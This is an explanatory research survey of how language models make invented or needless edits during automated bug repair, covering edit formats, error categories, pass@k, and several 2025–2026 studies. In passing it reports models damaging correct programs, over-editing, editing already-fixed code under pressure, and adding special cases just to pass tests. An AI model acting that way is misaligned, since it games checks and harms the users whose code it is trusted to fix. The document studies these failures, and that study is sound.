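# Hallucinated code edits in bug repair by language models, and whether giving the bug's location reduces them

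## How a language model edits a program and what counts as an invented statement

Automated program repair uses software to correct faulty programs. Older repair systems searched through small changes to the code or filled in templates of common fixes. Most current systems give the faulty program to a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and ask it for a correction. Sometimes the model proposes to change a line that the program does not contain, or its fix uses an undeclared variable. Researchers call this hallucination, the word they also use for invented facts and citations in prose.

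An obvious remedy is to tell the model where the bug is. Whether that could work depends on the kind of error, and the different kinds are easy to confuse.

A language model receives the program as text in its prompt, perhaps with an error report or a failing test, and produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It has no copy command, so if the answer has to repeat a line of the program, the model generates that line again. The new line usually matches the old one, but the procedure doesn't guarantee a match.

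### A small circuit with one bug

Verilog is a language for describing digital circuits, which engineers then simulate or turn into hardware. Its basic unit is the module, a block of circuit with named inputs and outputs. The names stand for signals on wires, so the statement `assign total = a + b;` keeps `total` equal to the sum at all times instead of computing it once. Engineers test a module by simulating it with a testbench, which is code that feeds in values and checks the outputs. *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023), a set of 156 circuit-writing exercises, compares the outputs with those of a reference design on both hand-picked and random inputs. A testbench can also contain assertions, conditions such as `total == a + b` that the simulator evaluates during the run and reports when they fail. Code must compile before it can be simulated, but code that compiles can still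 describe the wrong circuit, so *DeepRTL* (2025) reports compilation and test results separately.

Here is a module with a bug in it. The inputs are eight-bit numbers, and `total` has a ninth bit to hold the carry.

```
1  module adder (
2    input  [7:0] a,
3    input  [7:0] b,
4    output [8:0] total,
5    output       equal
6  );
7    assign total = a - b;
8    assign equal = (a == b);
9  endmodule
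```

Line 7 subtracts when it should add. This is a functional bug, a fault that compiles but makes the program or circuit behave wrongly. When `a` is 5 and `b` is 3, the testbench reads 2 instead of the expected 8.

### What each edit format makes the model repeat

The model can express its fix in several formats, and they differ in how much of the old program it has to reproduce. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff takes an old program $C$ and a new program $C'$ and returns a description of the change. Patch takes the old program and the description and returns the new program. For every pair of programs the two must satisfy

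$$\text{Patch}(C, \text{Diff}(C, C')) = C'.$$

This guarantee applies to descriptions that Diff has computed. A language model writes the description itself without running Diff, so it can write one that Diff would not return for $C$ and any possible $C'$. For example, if an edit quotes a line that does not exist in $C$, Patch has nowhere to apply it.

| Format | The correct fix in that format | What the model must reproduce |
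|---|---|---|
| Whole-file rewrite | All nine lines, with `+` in line 7 | The eight lines that stay the same |
| Search/replace edit | Find `assign total = a - b;` and put `assign total = a + b;` | The exact text of the old line |
| Unified diff | The old line with a minus sign, the new one with a plus sign, some neighbouring lines, and a header with line numbers | The old line, its neighbours and the numbers |
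| Line range | Replace line 7 with `assign total = a + b;` | The number 7 |

In a whole-file rewrite, the model outputs the entire corrected program. It doesn't quote the code it is replacing, so the edit can't fail because a quotation doesn't match. However, any copying mistake becomes part of the program. If the model writes `input [3:0] b` in line 3, the new file has a narrower input and no editing tool will report an error. Cheng and colleagues mention this risk of unintended changes, along with the more familiar complaint that rewriting a long file to alter one character is slow and expensive.

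A search/replace edit quotes the existing code to find and gives the code to replace it. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) instruct the model to copy the search text exactly and to make it just long enough to occur only once. (In the adder, the word `assign` alone would match two lines.) If the program does not contain the search text, their software leaves it unchanged. Working coding agents follow much the same rule. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent's Edit tool that requires the old text to be unique and to match the file exactly, including indentation. The agent must also have read the file earlier in the conversation.

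Unified diffs are the format that the version-control program git uses to display changes. To write one, a model must copy existing code exactly and calculate line numbers. *SWE-Tester* (2026) avoids the format because models often get precise line numbers wrong. It uses search/replace edits instead, which can express any change to a file. Cheng and colleagues also study diffs without line numbers, which rely on the surrounding code alone to locate each edit.

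Specifying an edit by line range requires the least text but gives the least protection against editing the wrong place. If somebody adds a comment at the top of the file after the model has read it, line 7 becomes `);`, and the edit overwrites that instead. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, distinguishes a clean failure, where the edit is not applied and the model can try again, from a silent failure, where the edit is applied in the wrong place and no error appears. Edits that quote the text to be replaced tend to fail cleanly, while those that give only line numbers tend to fail silently. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line was enough to corrupt almost every file. The lost bracket in the adder would cause a compiler error, but a longer file has many lines that could be overwritten without causing one.

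Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), whose repair system *Agentless* uses short edits, argue that these leave "less chances for hallucination" than generating the complete code. That seems right insofar as the model generates less text. But a short edit also requires the model to quote existing code correctly, which a whole-file rewrite does not, and the edit can fail if the quote is wrong.

### Four errors and how to check for them

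There is no agreed definition of hallucination in code. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) limits the term to code that is unfaithful to existing libraries or to context the user has supplied, and excludes plain syntax errors. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a much broader definition, which includes ordinary mistakes such as guessing the wrong operator. They count any patch that fails to compile, fails the developers' tests, or passes the tests but departs from what the developers intended.

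A hallucinated edit is a proposed change that depends on code absent from the program, including missing source text and undefined names. This narrower term is more useful for studying the effect of giving a model the bug's location. False bugs and over-editing often appear in the same experiments, but they are not hallucinated edits because the code they depend on exists.

Missing source text is code that an edit quotes as already in the program, though the program does not contain it:

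```
find:  assign total = a - c;
put:   assign total = a + b;
```

The replacement is correct, but the edit is useless because the adder has no such line. Searching the file for the quoted string is enough to detect this error, without running anything or judging the fix. Only whitespace makes the result ambiguous. Wang-Lin and colleagues try an exact match first and then accept search text that differs only in spaces and tabs, which a strict tool would reject. The measured amount of missing source text can therefore differ between two experiments even when the model output is identical.

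An undefined name is a variable, function, type or signal that new code uses although nothing defines it:

```
find:  assign total = a - b;
put:   assign total = a + b + carry_in;
```

This edit quotes the existing code correctly, changes the right line and corrects the operator, but the compiler rejects the module because nothing declares `carry_in`. Cai and colleagues call this a non-existent symbol reference. They distinguish it from a missing import, where the name exists somewhere but the file lacks the statement that makes it available.

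Compiling is a good but incomplete check for undefined names. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) lists references to undeclared variables and functions among the errors that can get past compilation and appear only when the program runs. Python, for example, looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it. In Verilog, the compiler by default creates a one-bit wire for an undeclared name on the left of an `assign`. The misspelling `assign totl = a + b;` would therefore compile but leave `total` without a value, and the error would appear only when the testbench runs.

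A false bug is a fault the model reports in code that is correct:

```
find:  assign equal = (a == b);
put:   assign equal = (a >= b);
```

The quoted line is in the program, every name has a declaration, and the result compiles, but the model invented the fault. Testing exposes the bad edit because, with inputs 5 and 3, the output `equal` changes from 0 to 1, while `total` is as wrong as before. Tests would miss a harmless edit, such as replacing the line with `(b == a)`, because the circuit would behave identically even though the reported fault would still be invented. Wang-Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by giving models C++ programs that already pass all the hidden tests, so they can treat any functional bug the model reports as false. For a program that does have a bug, researchers can compare the model's edit with the developer's fix.

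Over-editing means changing more of a program than the fix needs:

```
find:  assign total = a - b;
put:   wire [8:0] a_ext = {1'b0, a};
       wire [8:0] b_ext = {1'b0, b};
       wire [8:0] sum = a_ext + b_ext;
       assign total = sum;
```

The edit declares all three of the new names it uses, so none is undefined. The circuit is correct, but the edit takes four lines to do what changing one character would have done. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a Python function with a one-line boundary error. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and the result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) reports that over-editing occurs in both Python and Verilog, and that it worsened during training when the reward depended only on correctness.

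Tests cannot detect over-editing, because the over-edited program works, so detecting it requires a smaller fix for comparison. Zhu and colleagues know the smaller fix because they put the bugs into correct programs themselves. For bugs from real projects, the comparison is the developer's fix, which is a less precise standard because developers sometimes tidy up unrelated code in the same change. A repair can also differ from the reference without being wrong. Zhu and colleagues audited 100 passing repairs that were much larger than the known fix. Among the cases they could decide, about 82 percent contained unnecessary changes, and the rest were legitimate alternative fixes.

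The correct edit to the adder is short:

```
find:  assign total = a - b;
put:   assign total = a + b;
```

The edit matches, compiles, passes the testbench and agrees with the developer's fix. Comparing it with the developer's fix is useful even when the tests pass, because the tests can miss errors. A plausible patch is a fix that passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. For example, `assign total = a | b;` is plausible if the testbench tries only 4 and 3, because their bitwise OR and their sum are both 7.

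### The pass@k score

Most repair experiments report none of these errors separately. They report how often the result passes the tests, usually as pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes. The standard formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For each problem one samples n answers, with n at least as large as k, counts the c answers that pass, and computes

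$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then averages over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no passing answer.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the adder. Three are correct, four quote a line that does not exist, two use `carry_in`, and one changes line 8. Then n is 10 and c is 3, so pass@1 is 0.3. Of the 252 ways to pick five attempts from the ten, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that it is biased. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the n attempts must be independent samples from the same prompt.

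The score treats the seven failures alike. Four missing quotations and two undefined names count exactly as much as six wrong operators would.

### Locating the bug

Fault localisation is finding the file, function or line that causes a failure. Some older methods rank code as more suspicious when more failing tests and fewer passing tests execute it. Others compare the wording of the bug report with the code. Xia and colleagues use a language model for most of the localisation, in stages. The model first receives the issue report and a tree of the project's file names, and selects suspicious files. A separate search by similarity of content adds others. The model then receives only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, and selects some of them. Finally, it receives the full code of the selected classes and functions and selects places to edit, which may be single lines.

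How much a bug's location narrows the search depends on how specific it is. The adder's whole module fits in one file, so knowing the correct file excludes nothing, while knowing the correct line leaves one statement. In larger programs, the right file still doesn't show which function needs to change, as Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) stress in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*. Models are also prone to mismatch line labels, so *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) has the model return the text of a suspicious line together with its number.

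A supplied location is a bug location given to the model before it writes a fix. In experiments, the location may be known to be correct, usually because it was taken from the developer's own fix. *OdinEval* (2026) calls this the oracle condition and treats it as an upper bound rather than a realistic setting, because in practice the fix doesn't exist yet. Its oracle supplies the paths of the changed files but no line numbers, so even a correct location can be coarse. A predicted location comes from a localisation method and may be wrong. *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) tests both kinds as hints that the model is free to ignore. Other set-ups let the model edit only the supplied function, so a wrong prediction rules out any fix that has to change a different function.

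Suppose the prompt for the adder says that the bug is on line 7, `assign total = a - b;`. The prompt then contains the text the model has to quote, which should make misquoting it as `a - c` less likely. The editing software could also fill in the search text itself and leave the model to write only the replacement, so the model could not misquote the line. Telling the model only that the bug is somewhere in the file would have neither benefit. Giving the wrong line might prevent misquotation just as well as giving the right one, but a model told to fix line 8 could quote that line perfectly and then change a comparison that was already correct.

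The replacement, by contrast, is new text. The location specifies where to write it but not which signals exist; that information is in lines 2 to 5. Adders with a carry input are common in hardware code, so a model could plausibly write `carry_in` at line 7 with or without the location. Cai and colleagues gave their models the functions that the developers had changed, and some of the patches still used undefined names. Giving the location could even make this error more frequent if the prompt showed the suspicious line but left out the declarations.

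Suppose that supplying the location eliminates all four misquotations in the ten attempts above. Two of those four attempts become correct fixes, and the other two become edits that use the undefined name `carry_in`. Pass@1 rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and hallucinated edits fall from six to four, but undefined names double from two to four. Pass@1 reflects the improvement but not the change in the types of error.

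## Repeated bug-fixing of C++ programs, where models quote missing code

In an experiment published in September 2026, Wang-Lin and colleagues had a model review the same program repeatedly and accepted every change it proposed. Repeated review can show what happens after a model misquotes a program, which a single repair attempt cannot. Because their software had to handle edits that quoted a line missing from the program, their results list missing source text as a separate outcome.

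The programs came from CodeContests+, a collection of programming-contest problems with users' submissions and hidden tests. The sample consists of 20 problems picked at random and 40 C++ submissions to each, some correct and some not. The median submission is about 40 lines long. A submission counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem (23 on average) within a time limit. The two models are Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters.

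### One round of the loop

With search/replace edits, a round goes like this:

1. The software puts the current program into a prompt. The prompt contains no problem statement, no tests and no earlier version of the program.
2. The model writes a few sentences on what the program does and whether it looks correct. It then names the single most important bug and gives one edit to fix it. If it finds no bug, it writes "- None".
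3. The software looks for the search text. If the text is there, the software replaces it. If the text is missing, or the edit is malformed, the program stays as it was.
4. The resulting program goes into the next prompt.

With whole-file rewrites, the model's output goes straight into the next prompt.

What a missing quotation does to the loop depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. If the search text is missing, the program doesn't change, the next prompt is identical, and the model would repeat the same useless edit forever. The authors therefore stop a run as soon as a program recurs. At temperature 0.7 the next attempt can come out differently, and a run can last up to 100 rounds. (Some coding tools return an error message instead,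 which gives the model a reason to change its answer.)

### Repair and damage

Wang-Lin and colleagues measure two rates. The repair rate α is the chance that an incorrect program is correct one round later, and the damage rate β is the chance that a correct program is incorrect one round later:

$$\alpha = P(C_{t+1}\text{ correct} \mid C_t\text{ incorrect}), \qquad \beta = P(C_{t+1}\text{ incorrect} \mid C_t\text{ correct}).$$

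Both rates cover every round of a run. Even a run that starts from a correct program has a repair rate, because the model may break the program and later fix it. The results at temperature 0 were as follows.

| Model | Edit format | Starting program | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Search/replace | Correct | 0.062 | 0.293 |
| Gemini | Search/replace | Incorrect | 0.023 | 0.261 |
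| Gemini | Whole file | Correct | 0.040 | 0.165 |
| Gemini | Whole file | Incorrect | 0.101 | 0.073 |
| Qwen | Search/replace | Correct | 0.041 | 0.424 |
| Qwen | Search/replace | Incorrect | 0.004 | 0.440 |
| Qwen | Whole file | Correct | 0.016 | 0.099 |
| Qwen | Whole file | Incorrect | 0.019 | 0.063 |

With search/replace edits, then, Gemini broke a correct program in roughly three rounds out of ten and mended an incorrect one in about six out of a hundred. Whether another round is worth running depends on how many programs are correct already. If that share is $p$, one more round changes it by $(1-p)\alpha - p\beta$, which is positive only when

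$$p < \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

For the first row of the table, another round makes the collection worse if more than about 17 percent (0.062/0.355) of the programs already work. This threshold treats all programs as equally easy to break or mend, which they aren't. For Gemini's whole-file rewrites of incorrect programs, the threshold is 58 percent. That row is the only exception to the paper's conclusion that damage is at least as large as repair.

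The rates were lower at temperature 0.7. When Gemini started from correct programs, its damage rate fell only from 0.293 to 0.216 with search/replace edits, but from 0.165 to 0.015 with whole-file rewrites. Part of the drop may come from how rounds are counted, since a run can last 100 rounds and many of them may change nothing.

Neither rate measures hallucinated edits. An edit that quotes code missing from the program leaves the program unchanged, so more of these edits lower both the repair and damage rates. An edit with an undefined name usually stops the program from compiling, which counts as damage, but the damage rate doesn't separate programs that don't compile from programs that give wrong answers. The damage rate mostly reflects harm from false bugs.

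### Runs that go in circles

At temperature 0, some runs reach a program that the model no longer changes. With search/replace edits, this can happen because the model outputs "- None", because the search text is not in the program, or because the replacement is identical to the text it replaces. In one example of an identical replacement, Gemini's output described a `break` statement as misplaced, quoted the lines around it, and replaced them with the same lines. Most of the remaining cases are degenerate output, in which the model repeats a phrase until it reaches the length limit.

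Other runs never settle. In the shortest example, Gemini changes one line and then changes it back:

```
round 1   find:  q *= l - k + 1;
          put:   q *= l - k;

round 2   find:  q *= l - k;
          put:   q *= l - k + 1;
```

Gemini's explanations for these two edits described code that was not in the program. In round 1 it criticised the expression `l - k` and recommended `l - k + 1`, which the program already had. In round 2, with `l - k` now in the program, it criticised `l - k + 1`. Both times the search text was an exact copy of the program's code, so a check of the search text would find nothing wrong with either edit.

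Cycles were more common and longer with search/replace edits than with whole-file rewrites. The paper suggests that a model rewriting the whole file can keep its logic consistent, whereas a model limited to one fix per round has to compensate for each change in a later round. It also tests whole-file rewrites preceded by the same written reasoning, and attributes the difference to the edit format rather than the reasoning. The lack of memory presumably matters too, because the model can't tell that it is restoring a line it just removed. Some cycles alternate between correct and incorrect versions, so whether the user ends up with a working program depends on when the loop stops.

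There is less evidence about the missing source text. Wang-Lin and colleagues chart how often each kind of ending occurred but don't give the percentages. They print examples of identical replacements, degenerate output and a cycle, but none of a search text that failed to match, so it is unclear whether the typical failure was one wrong character in a real line or a statement the model had made up. Differences in spacing alone did not cause these failures, because the software tolerates them.

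### A "buggy code" direction in Qwen

The next experiment aimed to change how readily Qwen reports bugs by modifying its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer can push the model's output in a consistent direction.

To build the vector, they first asked Qwen whether each program contained a bug and had it answer with a single letter, Y or N. Programs for which it gave Y a probability above 0.9 formed one set, and programs for which it gave N a probability above 0.9 formed the other. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over each set and subtracted the N average from the Y average:

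$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{Y}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{N}}.$$

The sets are based on Qwen's own verdicts rather than the tests, so the vector represents Qwen calling a program buggy, not the program being buggy. From about layer 19, it separated the two sets almost perfectly. The vector resembled the direction that makes Y more likely than N no more than a random vector would, which suggests that the late layers were not simply preparing to output the letter Y. Adding the vector at layer 22 also changed how many issues Qwen counted in a program, a task that was not used to build the vector.

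During repair, the researchers added the vector, multiplied by a strength γ, to the activations at layer 22. With γ at −0.5, Qwen stopped editing, so every correct program stayed correct and it repaired none of the incorrect ones. With γ at +0.5, it proposed more fixes, but runs were only slightly longer because many ended early when the search text was not in the program. The researchers write that "the LLM hallucinates the code to fix".

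### Whether pressure to find a bug causes invented code

The model may invent a faulty line because it is under pressure to report a bug in a program that has none, but two other explanations fit the same result.

More runs may end in a misquotation because steering removes the other ways for a run to end. Suppose that in each round the model misquotes the program with probability 0.05 and answers "- None" with probability 0.20, and that nothing else stops a run. A fifth of the runs then end in a misquotation, after four rounds on average. If steering only prevents the answer "- None", all runs end in a misquotation, even though the model copies text as accurately as before. But the average run would also grow from four rounds to 20, and Qwen's runs hardly got longer. So its copying probably did get worse, unless cycles and degenerate output cut the runs short. Counting misquotations per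 attempted edit would show whether copying got worse.

The other explanation is that the vector damages Qwen's output in general, including its ability to copy text exactly. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues steered the same Qwen model with vectors built by the same subtraction, but for personas such as "evil" or "humorous". The text became less coherent whether they amplified or suppressed a persona, but the decline came sooner and was steeper with amplification. Scores on a standard knowledge test barely changed, so such damage is easy to overlook. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that average coherence scores fell to 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when researchers requested the same behaviour in the prompt. It also describes steering as "destructive" for precise formatting. Copying a line of C++ requires that kind of precision,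 since every character must match.

An example from Wang-Lin and colleagues suggests the same thing. They gave Qwen a program that prints "Hello, World!" and set γ to 0.7, somewhat stronger than in the repair runs. Qwen wrote that the program was both correct and contained a bug, attributed the bug to a "deprecated namespace", and produced a long string of meaningless tags. The deprecated namespace looks like a false bug, and the tags look like a model breaking down.

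A control vector would help separate the two. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) steered Google's Gemma-2 along a direction associated with incorrect code, and the model filled its answer with repeated 8s. A control direction unrelated to correctness, applied at the same strength, also ruined the output, so the breakdown wasn't evidence that the first direction represented incorrect code. Wang-Lin and colleagues compare steered runs only with unsteered ones. Their negative steering can't serve as the control, because the model then proposes no edits and so can't misquote code.

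Even if steering left the output intact, it would signal only that something is wrong. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which examines steering in another type of language model, suggests that such a general signal may be too coarse to repair code, because failing programs need different fixes, such as a different boundary condition or a different algorithm. The paper instead proposes interventions tied to the location and type of the error.

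### Pressure from the prompt

Changing the prompt is a cleaner test of pressure because it doesn't intervene on the activations. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models review short Python and Java programs, asking for either a verdict alone or a verdict with an explanation and a fix. The models rejected 10.6 percent of correct programs when asked for a verdict alone and 16.0 percent when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The share of buggy programs they accepted hardly changed. Farrag was replicating *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), in which Jin and Chen reported a larger effect. Averaged over their models and benchmarks, false rejections rose from 41.9 to 60.7 percent. In an earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), Jin and Chen attribute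 the effect to the required fix, which they say biases the model towards assuming that there is something to repair.

Farrag checked disputed programs against their written requirements and found real defects in 79 that had passed the tests, so some of the rejections were right. With corrected labels, the two rates fell to 3.7 and 5.9 percent. Wang-Lin and colleagues may likewise have treated some genuine bug reports on the contest programs as false. Their damage rate is less prone to this error because it counts only programs that fail tests they had previously passed.

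Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, varied the pressure to edit more directly. They gave coding agents, which can search a project and run its tests, 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 60.5 percent of cases when given only the bug report, and in 36.5 percent when also told to edit the code. When it was told to reproduce the bug first and make no changes if the bug was gone, the figure rose to 88.5 percent.

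Permission to leave the code unchanged mattered more than noticing that the bug was gone. When told to reproduce the bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that it was gone about 80 percent of the time, with or without that permission. It left the code alone in 80.5 percent of cases with the permission and 65.5 percent without it. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that models learn to act from training tasks that nearly always require a change. But with the permission, Sonnet also made fewer edits when an earlier patch had fixed the bug only partly or wrongly and the code still needed changes. It edited the code in 18.7 percent of these cases, compared with 29.3 percent when given the plain bug report. Negative steering had a similar but stronger effect on Qwen.

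An outright false accusation can have the same effect outside code repair. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) blamed agents for failures the agents had not caused, after their work had been verified as correct. The worst of 14 models damaged that work in 60 percent of runs. Stronger models often damaged it after finding the evidence that it was correct.

By these standards the C++ prompt is fairly mild. It states that the program "may or may not contain bugs" and gives the model an explicit way to report none. It does ask for the "most important bug", and the loop repeats the request after every change. But the missing problem statement may matter more. A contest program can look odd to anyone who doesn't know what it should compute, and the model has to guess its purpose before judging the code.

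These experiments are good evidence that pressure makes models report false bugs and make needless edits. None of them counted quotes of code missing from the program, so they don't establish that pressure makes a model misquote it. There is some reason to doubt that false bug reports and misquotes go together. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, extracted the checkable claims from the written reasoning of four models working as coding agents. At least 9.6 percent of the claims were false, but most of the false ones misstated how existing code behaves rather than referring to code that doesn't exist. Gemini made the same kind of error in the cycle above, where it quoted a line exactly but was wrong about it.

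The C++ results are also limited because both models are small and well behind the current frontier. Farrag found that the share of correct programs Claude Opus 5.5 rejected rose by only 1.9 percentage points when it had to explain and fix, compared with 7.8 points for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Larger models still see false bugs: the agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested made needless edits in 35 to 65 percent of cases, and *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports 60 to 90 percent in a similar test. But the damage rates of 0.29 and 0.42 come from two weak models working without tests or a problem statement, so they are not a good estimate for a current coding agent. It is unknown how often a larger model would quote missing text in this loop.

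### What false bugs cost a programmer

Nobody checks the edits in the C++ loop, so when a model tries to fix a bug that doesn't exist, it damages the program. When something does check the edits, a false bug instead delays the person waiting for a fix. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave 25 programmers up to two hours to repair nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers specify what each routine must achieve. A proof tool then checks the code against that specification without running tests. Ten programmers could consult GPT-4o mini, and the other 15 worked without a language model. The researchers recorded the participants' screens.

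The recordings show what the study calls a hallucination loop. The model guesses the fault wrongly, the programmer tries the suggested fix, the proof fails, and the programmer tries to repair the fix instead of questioning the guess. After several rounds, the programmer usually still doesn't know why the proof fails. "Hallucination" here means a plausible but baseless suggestion, which need not involve missing code.

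Reports of false bugs can also keep a user from finding the correct fix. On the hardest task, a faulty binary search, one participant pasted in the program, and the model listed several issues, some of them spurious, with several possible fixes. The participant tried the fixes one at a time and gave up before reaching the correct one. No participant with access to the model solved that task.

Overall, the programmers without the model solved more tasks correctly and submitted fewer wrong solutions. Huang and colleagues rightly avoid statistical conclusions, since one group had ten people and the other 15. GPT-4o mini was also a small model even then. Experienced programmers sent it about five prompts on average, and the others about 25. Novices solved more tasks with the model than without, mainly because it helped them with simple bugs, but the researchers consider them the most at risk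 from the loop because they are less able to recognise a bad suggestion.

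## Invented names and wrong locations in repairs of 832 Java bugs

In a study published in September 2026, Cai and colleagues asked three models to repair 832 Java bugs, then inspected 812 of the answers by hand and recorded what was wrong with each faulty patch. They counted how often a fix depended on code that didn't exist, though only for undefined names. The C++ experiments don't provide such a count.

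The bugs come from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. Each comes with the faulty program and the developers' fix and tests, at least one of which fails on the faulty program. The models were GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were competitive when the experiments began in November 2025 but are now well behind the best models. They worked without tools, so they couldn't open another file, compile a patch or run a test.

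### Four prompts for the same bugs

Every prompt contained the complete functions that the developers had changed to fix the bug, but not the rest of the source file. The baseline prompt added only a request for a minimal correct fix, without a failing test or bug report.

The other three settings added tests and a second task:

- **Finding the failing tests.** The prompt included every test that runs a class the developers had changed, and the model had to say which ones expose the bug. Some bugs have too many such tests for one prompt, so the researchers split them into batches of at most 300 and asked for a patch with each batch.
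- **Predicting the executed lines.** The prompt included only the failing tests. The model predicted which lines of the functions those tests run, wrote a patch, and then made the same prediction for the patched functions.
- **Writing new tests.** The prompt again included the failing tests. The model wrote a patch and then new tests, which should fail on the faulty program and pass on the fixed one.

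The table shows the percentage of the 832 bugs for which each model produced a plausible patch, judged by the developers' tests.

| Setting | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.4 | 21.0 | 26.3 |
| Finding the failing tests | 26.7 | 37.7 | 45.4 |
| Predicting the executed lines | 37.0 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Writing new tests | 35.2 | 37.3 | 46.5 |

The baseline scores are low because a model that is given a function but no sign of how it fails has to guess what is wrong. Adding the failing tests helped every model, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the tests from that of the second task.

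The last two rows are easier to compare because both prompts contained the same functions and tests. GPT-5 gained 9.4 percentage points when it predicted the executed lines, and DeepSeek gained 11.1. One difference is that the models traced the program's execution before writing the patch in that setting, but wrote the patch first in the other. Tracing may therefore have helped, although Claude gained less than two points and each model answered each prompt only once. The figures for finding the failing tests aren't directly comparable, because a bug split into batches counted as repaired only if every batch containing a failing test led to a plausible patch.

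The models were often wrong about the tests and the execution too. They identified exactly the right set of failing tests for 23.0 to 40.9 percent of bugs, and 30.5 to 48.4 percent of the new tests they wrote were valid. They tended to do better on these tasks when they also repaired the bug. On a scale from 0 (none of the right tests) to 1 (exactly the right tests), GPT-5's lists of failing tests averaged 0.607 for bugs it repaired and 0.214 for the rest. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. The better lists may not have caused the better patches, because a simple bug with few tests makes it easier both to list the failing tests and to repair the bug.

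They also compared batches with and without a failing test for the 404 bugs that had both. GPT-5 repaired 59 of these bugs only when the prompt contained a failing test and 36 only when it didn't. Claude repaired 17 only with a failing test and 50 only without one, which the researchers take as a sign that it makes poor use of failing tests. But Claude may have repaired more bugs without a failing test because it had more attempts at them. A bug counted as repaired if any batch in the group produced a plausible patch, and a bug with hundreds of tests but only one or two failing ones has more batches without a failing test.

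### What was wrong with 590 repairs

The 812 patches for manual inspection came from the three settings with tests, not from the baseline. Two annotators independently compared each patch with the developers' fix, the compiler errors and the test results. Their initial agreement was high (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and they settled disagreements with two senior colleagues.

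They labelled 590 of the 812 repairs, or 72.7 percent, as hallucinations. Adding up the paper's counts across models and settings gives this breakdown:

| What was wrong with the patch | Repairs | Share of the 590 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code that was not the cause | 271 | 45.9% |
| Changed relevant code but took the wrong approach | 109 | 18.5% |
| Used an undefined name | 65 | 11.0% |
| Made only part of the fix | 52 | 8.8% |
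| Used a wrong condition | 20 | 3.4% |
| Misused an existing function | 15 | 2.5% |
| Contained a syntax or structural error | 14 | 2.4% |
| Added an unnecessary condition | 14 | 2.4% |
| Added a special case just to pass the tests | 12 | 2.0% |
| Lacked an import or dependency | 11 | 1.9% |
| Other | 7 | 1.2% |

Only the 65 patches with undefined names clearly contain hallucinated edits. The study has no category for missing source text, so it provides no evidence about how often models misquote code.

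Undefined names account for 65 of the 90 patches in the three categories of compilation failure. Compilation failures can be much more common in other projects. *LLVM-Bench* (2026) tests repairs to the very large C++ codebase of the LLVM compiler. Only about 36 percent of the incorrect patches in that study could be applied to the code, and at most half of those compiled.

The undefined names were unevenly distributed:

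| Setting | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT-5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the failing tests | 4 of 94 | 5 of 94 | 6 of 94 | 15 of 282 |
| Predicting the executed lines | 8 of 87 | 12 of 87 | 0 of 87 | 20 of 261 |
| Writing new tests | 16 of 92 | 8 of 90 | 6 of 87 | 30 of 269 |
| All | 28 of 273 | 25 of 271 | 12 of 268 | 65 of 812 |

GPT-5 used an undefined name in about 4 percent of its sampled patches, compared with 9 percent for DeepSeek and 10 percent for Claude. The differences between settings are harder to interpret. The count was highest when models wrote new tests, but in that setting the researchers sampled individual tests rather than patches. Claude wrote 2,102 tests for the 832 bugs, and all the tests for one bug share a patch, so one bad patch could appear in the sample several times. The count was lowest when prompts could contain hundreds of tests, which refer to many of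 a project's classes and methods by name. Seeing those names may have helped the models, but the counts are too small to be confident.

### The right function was always in the prompt

The prompts included exactly the functions that the developers had changed, so in effect they gave every model the bug's correct function-level location. The models still used undefined names, and in 271 cases they changed code unrelated to the cause of the bug.

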